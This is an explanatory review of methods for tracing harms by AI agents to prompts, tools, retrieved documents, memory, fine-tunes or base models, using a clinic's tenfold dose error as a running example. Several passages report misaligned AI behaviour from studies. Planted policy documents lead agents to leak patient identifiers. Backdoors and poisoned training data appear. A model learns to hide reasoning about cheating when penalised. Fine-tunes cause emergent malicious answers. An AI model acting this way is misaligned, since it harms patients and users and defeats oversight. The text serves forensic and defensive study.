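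The researchers evaluated each version on 559 simulated cases. Over five rounds of training, the share of cases with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The company's model still handled fewer cases correctly from start to finish than GPT-5.4 did (94.1% against 96.8%). In live use, its customer satisfaction ratings ended up level with GPT-5.4's.

These figures describe the whole system, and good training could have produced them even if the attribution was often wrong. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the attribution was right, and they didn't test the system without it to measure its contribution. CARE therefore shows that a company can build controlled replay into a live service, but not how accurate the replay is.

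In one of the paper's cases, a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order from one restaurant, but the agent looked up an old order from another. The customer corrected it, but the next card on the screen showed the old order again. The agent should have asked which order the customer meant. But the tool that identifies orders had also kept returning the old one, so the fault could lie with the model, the tool or both. The paper doesn't say which was found to be at fault. Two replays would help separate these possibilities. In one, the tool would return no order, to see whether the model then asks. In the other, a different model would receive the same old order.

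### Live tools, rare failures and long lists of components

Websites may change between an incident and its replay, and a tool that sends money can't safely send it again. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations instead. An investigator can play back recorded tool results, but only until the altered system makes a request that the original never made. After that she needs a simulator, and any errors it makes can affect her findings. Because Canale and Soulis's shop was artificial, they could restore it exactly. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely their simulator matches real conversations.

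*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids the problem by replaying a single decision. The method holds all the earlier steps fixed, changes the model's input at one point, and compares repeated samples of its next action without carrying any out. This takes little compute and is safe, but a different next action doesn't prove that the harm would have been avoided, since the agent might still have caused it through other actions. This limitation hardly matters for the discharge assistant, because the page it writes is itself the harmful outcome.

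The model can be as hard to restore as a website. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a firm that deploys someone else's model can replay an incident only against the components it controls, and that the provider may have updated the model without notice. What investigators can learn from a replay therefore depends on what the parties saved.

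Some failures won't recur even when everything needed for a replay is in place. In the back-office experiment, 124 first attempts ended in a clear failure. Only 78 of those tasks failed again in at least one of two further attempts, and only 62 of the recorded runs kept failing reliably after a restart. The researchers could discard the other half, but an investigator with one injured patient can't switch to a case that is easier to reproduce. If 3,000 replays produce no error, she can be 95% confident that the error rate under the restored conditions is below about one in a thousand. The system could still be at fault, because a large hospital group may print that many pages in a week.

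An investigator can get more information about a rare failure in two ways. She can replay many similar prescriptions, though the results will then describe pages of this kind rather than this patient's page. Or, if the model's token probabilities are available, she can read the probability of a "5" at the point where the page should say "0.5", without waiting for the error to appear.

Testing every combination of components also becomes expensive as their number grows. If each of k components is either present or replaced, they have 2ᵏ combinations, which is 64 for the six layers of the clinic's system and over a million for 20 components. Testing them all is manageable for small sets. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of an agent's three tools, one of which was a fine-tuned model, and *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows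 via Shapley value* (2025) tested all 16 for four modules. Running each of the clinic's 64 combinations 100 times would take 6,400 runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated costs of $0.08 and $1.86 a run for two coding agents on the same model, and at those prices the total would be between about $500 and $12,000. That is affordable when investigating a serious injury, but 100 runs per combination would miss most rare failures.

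For longer lists of components, statisticians test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a plan to test five additions to a coding agent using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The design can estimate the effect of each addition and each pair, assuming that effects requiring three or more additions are negligible. It would suit a harm that requires both a fine-tune and a protocol, but it could mislead investigators if the harm also requires a particular system prompt. Comparing affected and unaffected clinics first can shorten the list. For example, if the same error appears on several hosts, the investigator can keep the serving software unchanged at first, which halves the number of combinations.

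## Tracing a harm to prompts, tools, retrieved documents and memory

An investigator can narrow down the possible causes further by reading the log of the run that caused the harm. A clinic's AI assistant may draw on hundreds of documents, instructions and stored notes, but only a few reached the model in that run, and a good log contains their text.

### Reading a run log

A language model sees the clinic's documents and patient records only through its context, so the log has to contain the assembled context of every call, not just the user's question and the final answer. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) also includes in a full trace the original request, the model's plan or reasoning where available, each tool's inputs and response, and any changes in the environment. Pustozerova and colleagues would add every read from and write to memory, and a record of what each agent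 delegated and to which other agent.

Suppose the clinic has split its discharge assistant into two agents, a writer that drafts the page and a checker that approves it. The log of the tenfold dose might look like this:

| Step | Entry | Daily dose in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer requests the patient's prescription from the tool | None |
| 2 | Tool returns the prescription | 0.5 mg |
| 3 | Writer searches the clinic's documents | None |
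| 4 | Search returns three passages, one from the outdated protocol | 5 mg |
| 5 | Scaffolding assembles the context: system prompt, prescription and passages | 0.5 mg and 5 mg |
| 6 | Writer drafts the page | 5 mg |
| 7 | Writer hands the draft to the checker without the prescription | 5 mg |
| 8 | Checker approves the page | 5 mg |

At each step she compares the input with the output. The prescription tool returned the right dose, so it did not cause the error. If it had returned 5 mg, the writer would have copied a wrong figure correctly, and the tool would be at fault. Nag and colleagues make the same distinction with an air fare. If a tool returns $5,000 and the model reports $1,000, the model made the mistake. In the clinic's log, the writer received the right dose at step 6 but wrote the wrong one. The checker approved the error, but it had not received the prescription, so the problem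 there is the hand-over at step 7.

Some causes appear in a log only as missing information. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When the order system rejects the request because of too much traffic, the agent gives generic advice. They also mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding didn't pass on all the error messages. In both cases, everything in the agent's context may be true.

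The entries can also appear in the wrong order. Agents may run in parallel on several machines, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn about delays and unsynchronized clocks. If the checker's clock is two seconds behind, its approval may seem to come before the draft.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and may name the passage they relied on. This is a useful lead, but it doesn't prove what caused the answer. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and it learned to hide the behaviour.

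She should also check that the agent made an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out problems with the test and the environment, because a broken dependency, an outdated test or a missing permission can make a correct action look wrong. In the clinic, that means comparing the prescription with what the doctor intended.

### The decisive error and the visible failure

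People usually notice a failure some time after the mistake that caused it. Researchers call that mistake the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one example, a team of agents had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the team answered five films, when the correct number was six. The web search at step 12 had worked properly, and the decisive error was at step 16.

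The gap between the cause of a failure and its first visible sign can be much longer. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs of 40 to 100 steps each. The experiment repeatedly continued each run from different points to estimate how likely the agent still was to succeed. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and it was never the last step. In one 51-step attempt to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, the decisive step was the 12th. The agent did not edit any code until step 31, and the first explicit sign of failure came at step 35, so someone who read back ten steps from the error message would have missed the cause.

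Researchers disagree about which step to blame. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest point where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent, because the system could have recovered until then.

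In the clinic's log, the origin is arguably step 4, where the search returned the outdated protocol. Deng and colleagues' definition points to the draft at step 6. If the checker had received the prescription and still approved the page, Chen and colleagues' rule would point to step 8. The clinic maintains the protocol, a vendor supplies the writer's model, and a third company might supply the checker. If an investigator reports only "the decisive step", her choice of definition may therefore determine which of the three organisations is implicated. She should say which definition she used and, if several steps qualify, list them all.

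*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the idea that every failure has a single correct attribution. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, accepts several expert views of the same run. The paper argues that language models have done poorly at attribution largely because they were tested on benchmarks that accept only one answer. This is partly right, since it makes little sense to mark one of two repairs wrong if either would have prevented the harm. But a method that can give several answers is more likely to include a good one, so its score should account for how many steps it names.

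### How accurately automated methods find the step

The log of a long run may fill hundreds of pages, so researchers have tried using language models to read it. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, some assembled by an algorithm and others built by people. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The benchmark's creators tried three simple methods, in which a model read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. They reported 53.5% accuracy at identifying the responsible agent.

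Newer models have helped less than one might expect. When Deng and colleagues repeated the read-it-all method with three models from 2026, it identified the right agent about 62% of the time and the exact step only 15 to 18% of the time.

Their own method, DeFA, first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and how later steps used it, and prompts the model to predict, from the log alone and without rerunning anything, which correction would have made the run succeed. With the best of the three models, DeFA identified the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs, about nine percentage points more than the best competing method.

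| Benchmark | Failed runs | Origin of the failures | Right agent | Exact step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Agents' own mistakes | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | 300 | Errors that researchers inserted | 85.4% (89 runs) | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Agents' own mistakes | 66.7% | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |

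DeFA's gain is mostly in finding the exact step. If an answer within three steps of the marked one counts as correct, DeFA scores 71.7% on Who&When and the simple read-it-all method scores 68.5% with the same model. With another model, the read-it-all method scores higher. An investigator who only wants to know which part of a long log to read closely may therefore do about as well with the read-it-all method. An investigator does need the exact step when neighbouring steps belong to different companies.

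TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, shows that tracing a failure to the right step depends heavily on what the log records. They recorded 380 runs of three agent systems, of which 220 failed, and saved the full input to every step along with the agents' settings and code. Methods given only the agents' outputs found the exact step 17% of the time. This rose to 30% with the full trace, and to 33% when the methods could also rerun the system from a suspected step. Recording the inputs therefore helped far more than rerunning did. These tests used older models than Deng and colleagues did, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Who&When contains only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of its cases developers could not reliably identify the cause from those logs.

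For these scores, the method was also given the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full trace fell from 30% to 26%. Needing the answer wouldn't hinder the clinic's investigator, who knows the right dose, but it matters when experts disagree about what the system should have done.

People also find the task difficult. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

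### Why the highest scores may mislead

Accuracy is much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then inserts an error, so the starting point of each failure is known without annotators. Even the read-it-all method finds the right step about 70% of the time, compared with 18% on the original Who&When using the same model. Inserted errors are evidently easier to find than agents' own errors.

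In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word-counting classifier that examines each step without access to earlier ones. In runs from ALFAgent, a text-game agent, it identified the faulty step in all 311 cases. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, identified it in 58.8%. Each error was inserted by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the ALFAgent logs contain no reasoning after that step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is therefore correct 99.7% of the time.

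A model trained on these runs can learn the shortcut. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the ALFAgent answers, and both scored at least 99.7%. The researchers then filled in plausible reasoning after the error, leaving the error unchanged. The fine-tuned models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while the scores of models without that training, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, fell by at most 9.

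DeFA uses models without such training, so the audit doesn't show that DeFA's 80.3% came from shortcuts. The audit also covered reasoning text in only two of the benchmark's eight systems. The classifier may have succeeded partly because some inserted errors are obvious. For example, a step that declares a book ready to be placed before anyone has found it may sound wrong. But a clinic's failures will look more like the errors agents make themselves than like inserted ones.

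Another benchmark, AFTraj, allows a direct comparison because it mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 natural failures. A word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 tied on the whole set at 50.3%. On the inserted errors the classifier led by 65.7% to 48.1%, and on the natural failures GPT-4.1 led by 54.5% to 20.0%. Change the mix and you change the winner. (The inserted errors also include every coding task, which may account for some of the difference.)

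For now, an automated method can suggest where to look, and replaying the run with the suspected step corrected can test the suggestion. A vote among several models is no substitute for the replay, since *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that combining automated readers doesn't by itself make an attribution reliable. The paper also accepts "unresolved" as the correct verdict when the evidence fits several causes.

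### Measuring the influence of each passage

Once the investigator has found the decisive model call, she can use context attribution to identify which part of its context produced the error. She removes passages at random and measures how the probability of the original output changes.

She divides the context into n passages, which may be documents, paragraphs or single lines of the system prompt. For each test she keeps a random half of them. Let vᵢ be 1 if she keeps passage i and 0 if she removes it, and let p(v) be the probability that the model now gives to the words it originally wrote. She converts this probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a sum of effects better:

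f(v) = ln[p(v) ÷ (1 − p(v))].

She then fits a linear model to the results,

f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

by choosing the values of b and w that minimise

Σ (f(v) − predicted f(v))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where the first sum runs over the tests. The weight wᵢ is the score of passage i. A large positive weight means that the passage made the output more likely. The last term pushes small weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few passages matter, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

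She should measure the probability of the disputed words, "5 mg", not the whole page. Otherwise the scores will mostly reflect passages that influenced the greeting or the advice about meals.

Suppose the model writes "5 mg" with a probability of 90% when the outdated protocol is in the context and 2% when it isn't, regardless of which other passages she removes. The log-odds are 2.2 and −3.9, so the protocol gets a weight of about 6.1 and every other passage gets a weight near zero, ignoring the small effect of λ.

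The amount of computation depends on the number of tests. With 50 passages, removing them one at a time takes 50 calls, and testing every combination would take about 10¹⁵. An ordinary linear fit needs at least 51 calls, but with the penalty on small weights, fewer can be enough if only a few passages matter. In each of these calls, the model processes about half the context and generates no new text, so 100 tests take about as much computation as reading the full context 50 times. This assumes that the provider reveals the probability of a given text. If it doesn't, she has to generate many answers for each test and count how often "5 mg" appears. At 50 answers per test, 100 tests require 5,000 calls.

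### When two passages say the same thing

The method can fail badly when information is repeated. Suppose a drug leaflet repeats the protocol's 5 mg, and either document alone would raise the probability of the error to 90%. Removing only one of them then has no effect, as with any two faults that are each enough to cause an error.

Random removal does better, because a quarter of the tests leave out both. But each document now gets a weight of only 3.0, half of what the protocol scored alone. The fitted model also predicts that deleting one of them would cut the probability of the error to 66%, when it would really stay at 90%. With more copies the weights shrink quickly. If k passages say the same thing, each gets

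6.1 ÷ 2ᵏ⁻¹,

which for five copies is about 0.4. A false dose that appears in five documents could therefore look less important than an unrelated passage with a modest effect.

The scores can also be the same for passages that duplicate each other and passages that cause an error only in combination. Suppose the error occurs only when the context contains both the outdated protocol and the instruction to avoid decimals. Each again gets a weight of 3.0, as the duplicates did. Deleting either passage would now prevent the error, whereas the clinic would have to delete both duplicates.

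She can tell them apart by testing the four combinations of the two highest-scoring passages, as she would with whole components. She can also look for near-identical passages first and remove them as a group. Or she can keep fewer passages in each test. If she keeps only a fifth of them, each of the five copies scores 2.5 instead of 0.4, though a model with so little context may behave differently from the one that wrote the page.

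A high score doesn't mean that a passage is wrong. If 5 mg had been the correct dose, the prescription might have scored highest. The method also covers only the call she is testing. If a misleading document at step 4 had caused the writer to run a different search later, she would need to rerun the agent from step 4 to see the effect.

### The altered prompt behind Grok's behaviour

A system prompt reaches the model in every conversation, so a bad line in it can cause the same failure for many unrelated users. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in conversations about other topics. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt. According to the company's statement, which Ezell and colleagues quote, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

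Users could see Grok raising the same topic in unrelated conversations, but they couldn't see its system prompt. That pattern suggests a shared cause, which could be an instruction, a change to the model or something in the serving software. An outsider might have narrowed this down by testing the same version of Grok through an API, where, as Ezell and colleagues note, a model may come without the developer's system prompt. If Grok had stayed on topic there, the prompt would have become the most likely cause. xAI could check directly by comparing the prompt before and after the change and rerunning a few conversations with each version.

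The public explanation depends on xAI's own account. It fits Grok's behavior well but may be incomplete, because an instruction about one topic doesn't have to affect answers about others. Another model might have followed the same instruction only when somebody asked about South Africa. To find out how much Grok's training contributed, xAI would have had to test the altered prompt on other models too.

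### Corrupted documents in a shared store

Retrieval data are harder to check than a prompt, because a store may hold thousands of documents from many authors, and one bad entry can affect every agent that searches it. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when somebody uploads a false policy document to such a store. To produce a company report, one agent retrieved policies, a second summarised them and a third wrote the text. The false document led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibited.

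The company in their opening example sees the violation, assumes the model is at fault and retrains it. The document stays in the store, so the violation recurs in a later report and the company retrains the model again.

Ahad and colleagues tested whether existing tools would make the same mistake by applying the three methods from Who&When to 64 cases in which a planted document had caused the harm. The method that repeatedly halves the log attributed the harm to the model in all 64. The abstract reports this as the attribution system's result, but the other two methods gave different results. Reading the whole log at once attributed the harm to memory in 32 cases and to the model in the other 32, while judging step by step returned "ambiguous" every time. None of these results is good, but a company that received all three would have had a reason to check the store before retraining the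 model.

Ahad and colleagues also argue, with a formal proof, that a system with a corrupted store can produce the same logs as a misaligned model with a clean one. The argument holds only for an auditor who examines just the model's behaviour and takes the retrieved policy to be genuine without checking where it came from. For 59 of the 65 planted documents that worked as intended, the agent's written reasoning cited the document as its authority, so anyone reading that reasoning could have identified which document to investigate.

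They then compared two ways of finding the document:

- RAGForensics, a method from 2025, looks for suspicious content. It found none of the planted documents in 25 scenarios, because they read like ordinary policies.
- Ahad and colleagues' own test removes documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the system several times after each removal. The first document whose removal stops the harm is the suspected cause. This found the planted document in 21 of 24 scenarios. (In the 25th, the harm did not recur when they reran it.)

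The removal test raised no false alarms in the 14 scenarios without a planted document, but with so few scenarios the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%. The 25 scenarios also reused only eight planted documents, so the result of 21 out of 24 is less certain than it looks. RAGForensics may do much better against openly malicious documents, since Ahad and colleagues chose theirs to pass content filters. For an investigator, the comparison favours testing a document's effect over judging its text.

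Removing documents one at a time misses duplicates, as described above. The test is also slow in a large store. Ahad and colleagues' store held 90 ordinary documents, and at five runs per removal, a full search would take about 450 runs. A clinic with 10,000 documents would need 50,000 runs, unless its log shows which few documents the model received.

### Memory that carries a cause from one run to another

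Some agents save notes from their work and reuse them, so the cause of a harm may lie in a run from weeks or months earlier. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, points out that even information that was harmless when saved can become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely than its source justified.

Suppose that in March a doctor correctly tells the discharge assistant that one patient should take 5 mg of a drug. The assistant saves the note "Use 5 mg for this drug." In May it retrieves the note while writing for a patient whose prescription is 0.5 mg. The May log contains the note but not the conversation behind it. The investigator needs the March log, if it still exists, to learn that the doctor was right and that the assistant had dropped the patient's name. This is why Pustozerova and colleagues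 want every write to memory recorded, as well as every read.

Agents may also trust their memory more than they should. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), agents rejected misleading advice from another agent but followed it when they recalled it from a shared record of past successes.

A bad entry can also spread. In Ahad and colleagues' system, the agents saved their finished reports to the same store from which they retrieved policies, so each report written under the false policy became another document that later runs could retrieve. The harm reached its full level within five sessions and stayed there through the twentieth. In the three scenarios where the removal test failed, one model kept including patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store from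 earlier sessions.

If an error continues after an investigator deletes a suspect note, the investigator can't conclude that the note didn't cause it, because the assistant may have written other entries while relying on that note. A better test is to restore the whole memory store to its state just before the note appeared, if somebody kept a copy, and then run the system with and without the note. Repair is harder than diagnosis because the clinic also has to find everything the assistant wrote while relying on the note. The survey found little evidence on how well anyone can do that.

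## Separating the fine-tune from the base model

When the evidence points to the model rather than the clinic's documents and prompts, the fault could still lie with either the provider or the medical vendor. Both companies trained the same weights, and an investigator can't tell from a wrong dose alone whose training produced it.

### Running the base model alone

The simplest test is to give the base model the same input without the fine-tune. The investigator can switch off the fine-tune if the vendor supplied it as an adapter, but she needs a copy of the original model if the vendor retrained the base model's weights. She then runs both versions many times and counts how often each changes 0.5 mg to 5 mg.

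Suppose the base model always writes 0.5 mg. The fine-tune then made a difference, but the vendor's letters may not have been faulty. The base model may already have had a slight tendency to replace unusual doses with common ones, too weak to appear in a few hundred runs, and fine-tuning on ordinary letters may have strengthened it. Or the provider may have trained the base model to query a dose that disagrees with another document, and fine-tuning on letters that contain no queries may have removed that safeguard. In either case, the same letters might have done no harm on a different base model.

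The test can also wrongly clear a fine-tune. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits models for faulty examples planted in their training data. It flagged 77 of 108 poisoned models, but missed an attack that planted the word "birds", because the base model also used that word in verse. Similarly, if the base model already writes 5 mg every time, the comparison shows no effect from the letters, even if they would have caused the error in any other model.

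A base model may also refuse the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal as a good outcome when any answer would be harmful, as with a request for dangerous instructions. It excludes refusals when the question has a right answer, because a refusal gives no answer to mark. Excluding them suits a question about a dose, but the investigator should still report them, since a fine-tune that replaces refusals with wrong answers has removed a safeguard.

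She learns more by adding a third model, trained from the same base on correct answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on medical, legal or security advice. When asked unrelated questions, versions trained on subtly harmful advice gave misaligned answers (broadly, harmful or malicious ones) 17 to 35% of the time. Versions trained on good advice in the same subjects did so at most 0.42% of the time. The harm therefore came from the content of the advice, not from fine-tuning itself. To run this test on the discharge assistant, someone would have to correct the doses in the vendor's letters and retrain the model.

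### Training another base model on the same data

The opposite test keeps the vendor's training and changes the base model. The investigator can't simply move the fine-tune across, because an adapter consists of adjustments to one particular model's weights. She needs the letters, the training settings and a new training run, and the vendor may be unwilling or unable to share letters about real patients. With both tests she can narrow down the explanations:

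| Original base model alone | Another base model trained on the letters | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | Wrong dose | The letters cause the error on more than one base model |
| Correct dose | Correct dose | The error needs both the letters and the original base model |
| Wrong dose | Correct dose | The original base model causes the error |
| Wrong dose | Wrong dose | Each may be enough to cause the error, or both base models may share the fault |

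Domingues and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of base model can matter. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause misbehaviour outside their own subject, with one set of training settings. They then measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

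(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Versions trained on harmless answers to the same prompts barely changed.

Anyone who had tried the 13 datasets only on Qwen3.8 would have judged them harmless. The reason the models differ so much is less clear. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The adapters may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because its unusual architecture let them alter the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each pairing of model and dataset also had only one training run. An investigator should try more than one replacement base model and train each several times with different random seeds.

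### Estimating the effect of a training stage

Retraining a large base model to see what one part of its training did would be far too expensive for most investigations. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose an estimate called the AA-Score, short for accountability attribution score. Developers train models in stages, such as pretraining on general text, medical fine-tuning and safety training, and each stage consists of many small updates to the weights. The AA-Score estimates how the finished model would behave if one stage's updates had never happened and the other stages had gone ahead. The effect of stage S on an output x is

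τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ₛ),

where θ stands for the finished model's weights, θ₋ₛ for the weights it would have had without the stage, and γ for a measure of behaviour, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "5 mg".

Nobody has the second set of weights, so the method approximates the difference:

1. It takes the recorded change that each update in the stage made to the weights.
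2. It carries each change forward through the rest of training. A small change in the weights alters later updates too, and the method predicts by how much from the curvature of the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
3. It adds up the resulting changes in the final weights and multiplies them by the gradient of γ, which shows how the behaviour responds to small changes in each weight.

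The result is

τ ≈ ∇γ(x, θ) · Σ Eₜ,

where Eₜ is the estimated effect of update t on the final weights. The first two steps don't depend on x, so an investigator can reuse them for any number of disputed outputs.

This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the effect of a change as proportional to its size. That works for small changes, but a long stage can move the weights a long way. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

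(L × D² ÷ 2) × e^(2ηΛ(K − s)).

Here D is the total size of the stage's updates, η is the learning rate (how large each update is), Λ measures how unstable training is, K − s is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, and L gathers the remaining terms. The exponential factor grows with K − s, which makes early stages hard to attribute. If 2ηΛ were 0.001, a further 1,000 updates would multiply the factor by 2.7, and a further 10,000 by about 22,000. Actual errors may be much smaller than this limit, but the guarantee is weakest for the base model's training, which comes first.

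To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained models with one stage left out. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test examples.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Finding enlarged hearts in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

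On CelebA, the estimates improve for later stages, as the error limit suggests. On the X-rays, the last stage has the worst estimate, so accuracy doesn't depend only on how late a stage comes. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size, since estimates that doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly.

In another test, they divided the comment classifier's training into ten stages and scored each for how much it taught the model to detect mentions of religious identity, which can wrongly make a comment look toxic. Retraining without the three highest-scoring stages made the model less likely to detect them. An investigator could use the score to decide which stages to leave out when retraining.

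None of these tests separated a base model from a fine-tune. In all three tasks, the model was already pretrained, and the stages were short rounds of further training. The models were also small. The largest language model in the timing tests had 410 million weights, and only its adapter, with under 800,000 weights, was trained. Zhang and colleagues describe use on large models as an open question.

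The method also needs the gradients and optimiser states (the training program's running record of recent updates) from throughout training. Saving them made training three to six times slower for the image models but added only 10 to 20% to training time for adapters. A medical vendor could accept that increase. Only the provider could have saved this data for the base model, and it would have had to start before anyone knew of the harm.

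A less technical difficulty is that a model without pretraining couldn't write a discharge page, so by this test the base model helped cause every error the assistant made. Comparing the base model with a different one would again require retraining.

### Tracing an error to training examples

If the fine-tune looks responsible, the vendor will want to know which of its letters to correct. The direct method is to remove one letter, retrain, see whether the error persists, and repeat for every letter. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The influence of training example z on a disputed output q is

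I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the model's loss on an example. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the training example pushes the weights, and ∇L(q) shows how the output depends on them. If the two point the same way, the example made the output more likely. H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures that shows how far a push in each direction would really move the weights.

For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work has applied these approximations to models with 7 and 35 billion weights. The documents that stated a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true for neural networks.

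Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small models by training the models with and without the text that should matter. The methods did well on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the relevant pattern, as in "There are few cars". For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, the figure was at most 35%. With one method, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, for example Paris but not France.

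A wrong dose is more like a fact than a point of grammar, and removing facts from a model by removing training data proved difficult. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts for which it had enough evidence. The researchers retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and without many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts and kept the rest. Some of those it kept may have been lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test, but the vendor shouldn't assume that deleting every letter with the wrong dose would remove the error.

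Planted errors in fine-tuning data are easier to find, at least with newer methods. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed two kinds of faulty examples into ordinary training data for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One kind taught the model to give harmful answers, and the other installed a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off a chosen behaviour. The table shows how many of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted.

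| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 6–23% | 3–5% |
| LESS, a later gradient method | 43–56% | 5–10% |
| RepT, the paper's own method | 98–100% | about 100% |

RepT compares a training example with the disputed output by looking at the model's internal state just before it answers and how that state would have to change to produce the answer. It finds examples that the model processes in a similar way, but doesn't estimate what would happen without them. That is enough when the planted examples share a distinctive trigger. Subtler faults are harder to find, and a wrong dose in an otherwise ordinary letter might not stand out. *f-INE* (2025), which allows for randomness in training, ranked training examples to find instructions written to turn a model against Joe Biden. It placed over 60% of them in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS and 20%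 by chance.

Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough for influence to be calculated very accurately. Removing an example still produced different rankings from giving it more weight, and changing the measure of behaviour also changed the rankings. For the clinic, the behaviour to measure is again the disputed dose, not the whole page.

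Removing examples one at a time also misses the combined effect of similar examples. If 300 letters give the dose as 5 mg, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, as with duplicate passages in a model's context. The vendor should remove suspect letters as a group, retrain and test again. This is practical with an adapter and a few thousand letters, but larger studies need a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check attributions by retraining, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

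### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Bad outputs don't always resemble the bad training data that caused them, though the search described so far assumes they do. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational.

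*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, with a slightly stronger effect from the subtle kind, while correct answers did not. If bad advice about cars in the training data made a hospital's assistant hostile to patients, the hospital would probably not think to check that data.

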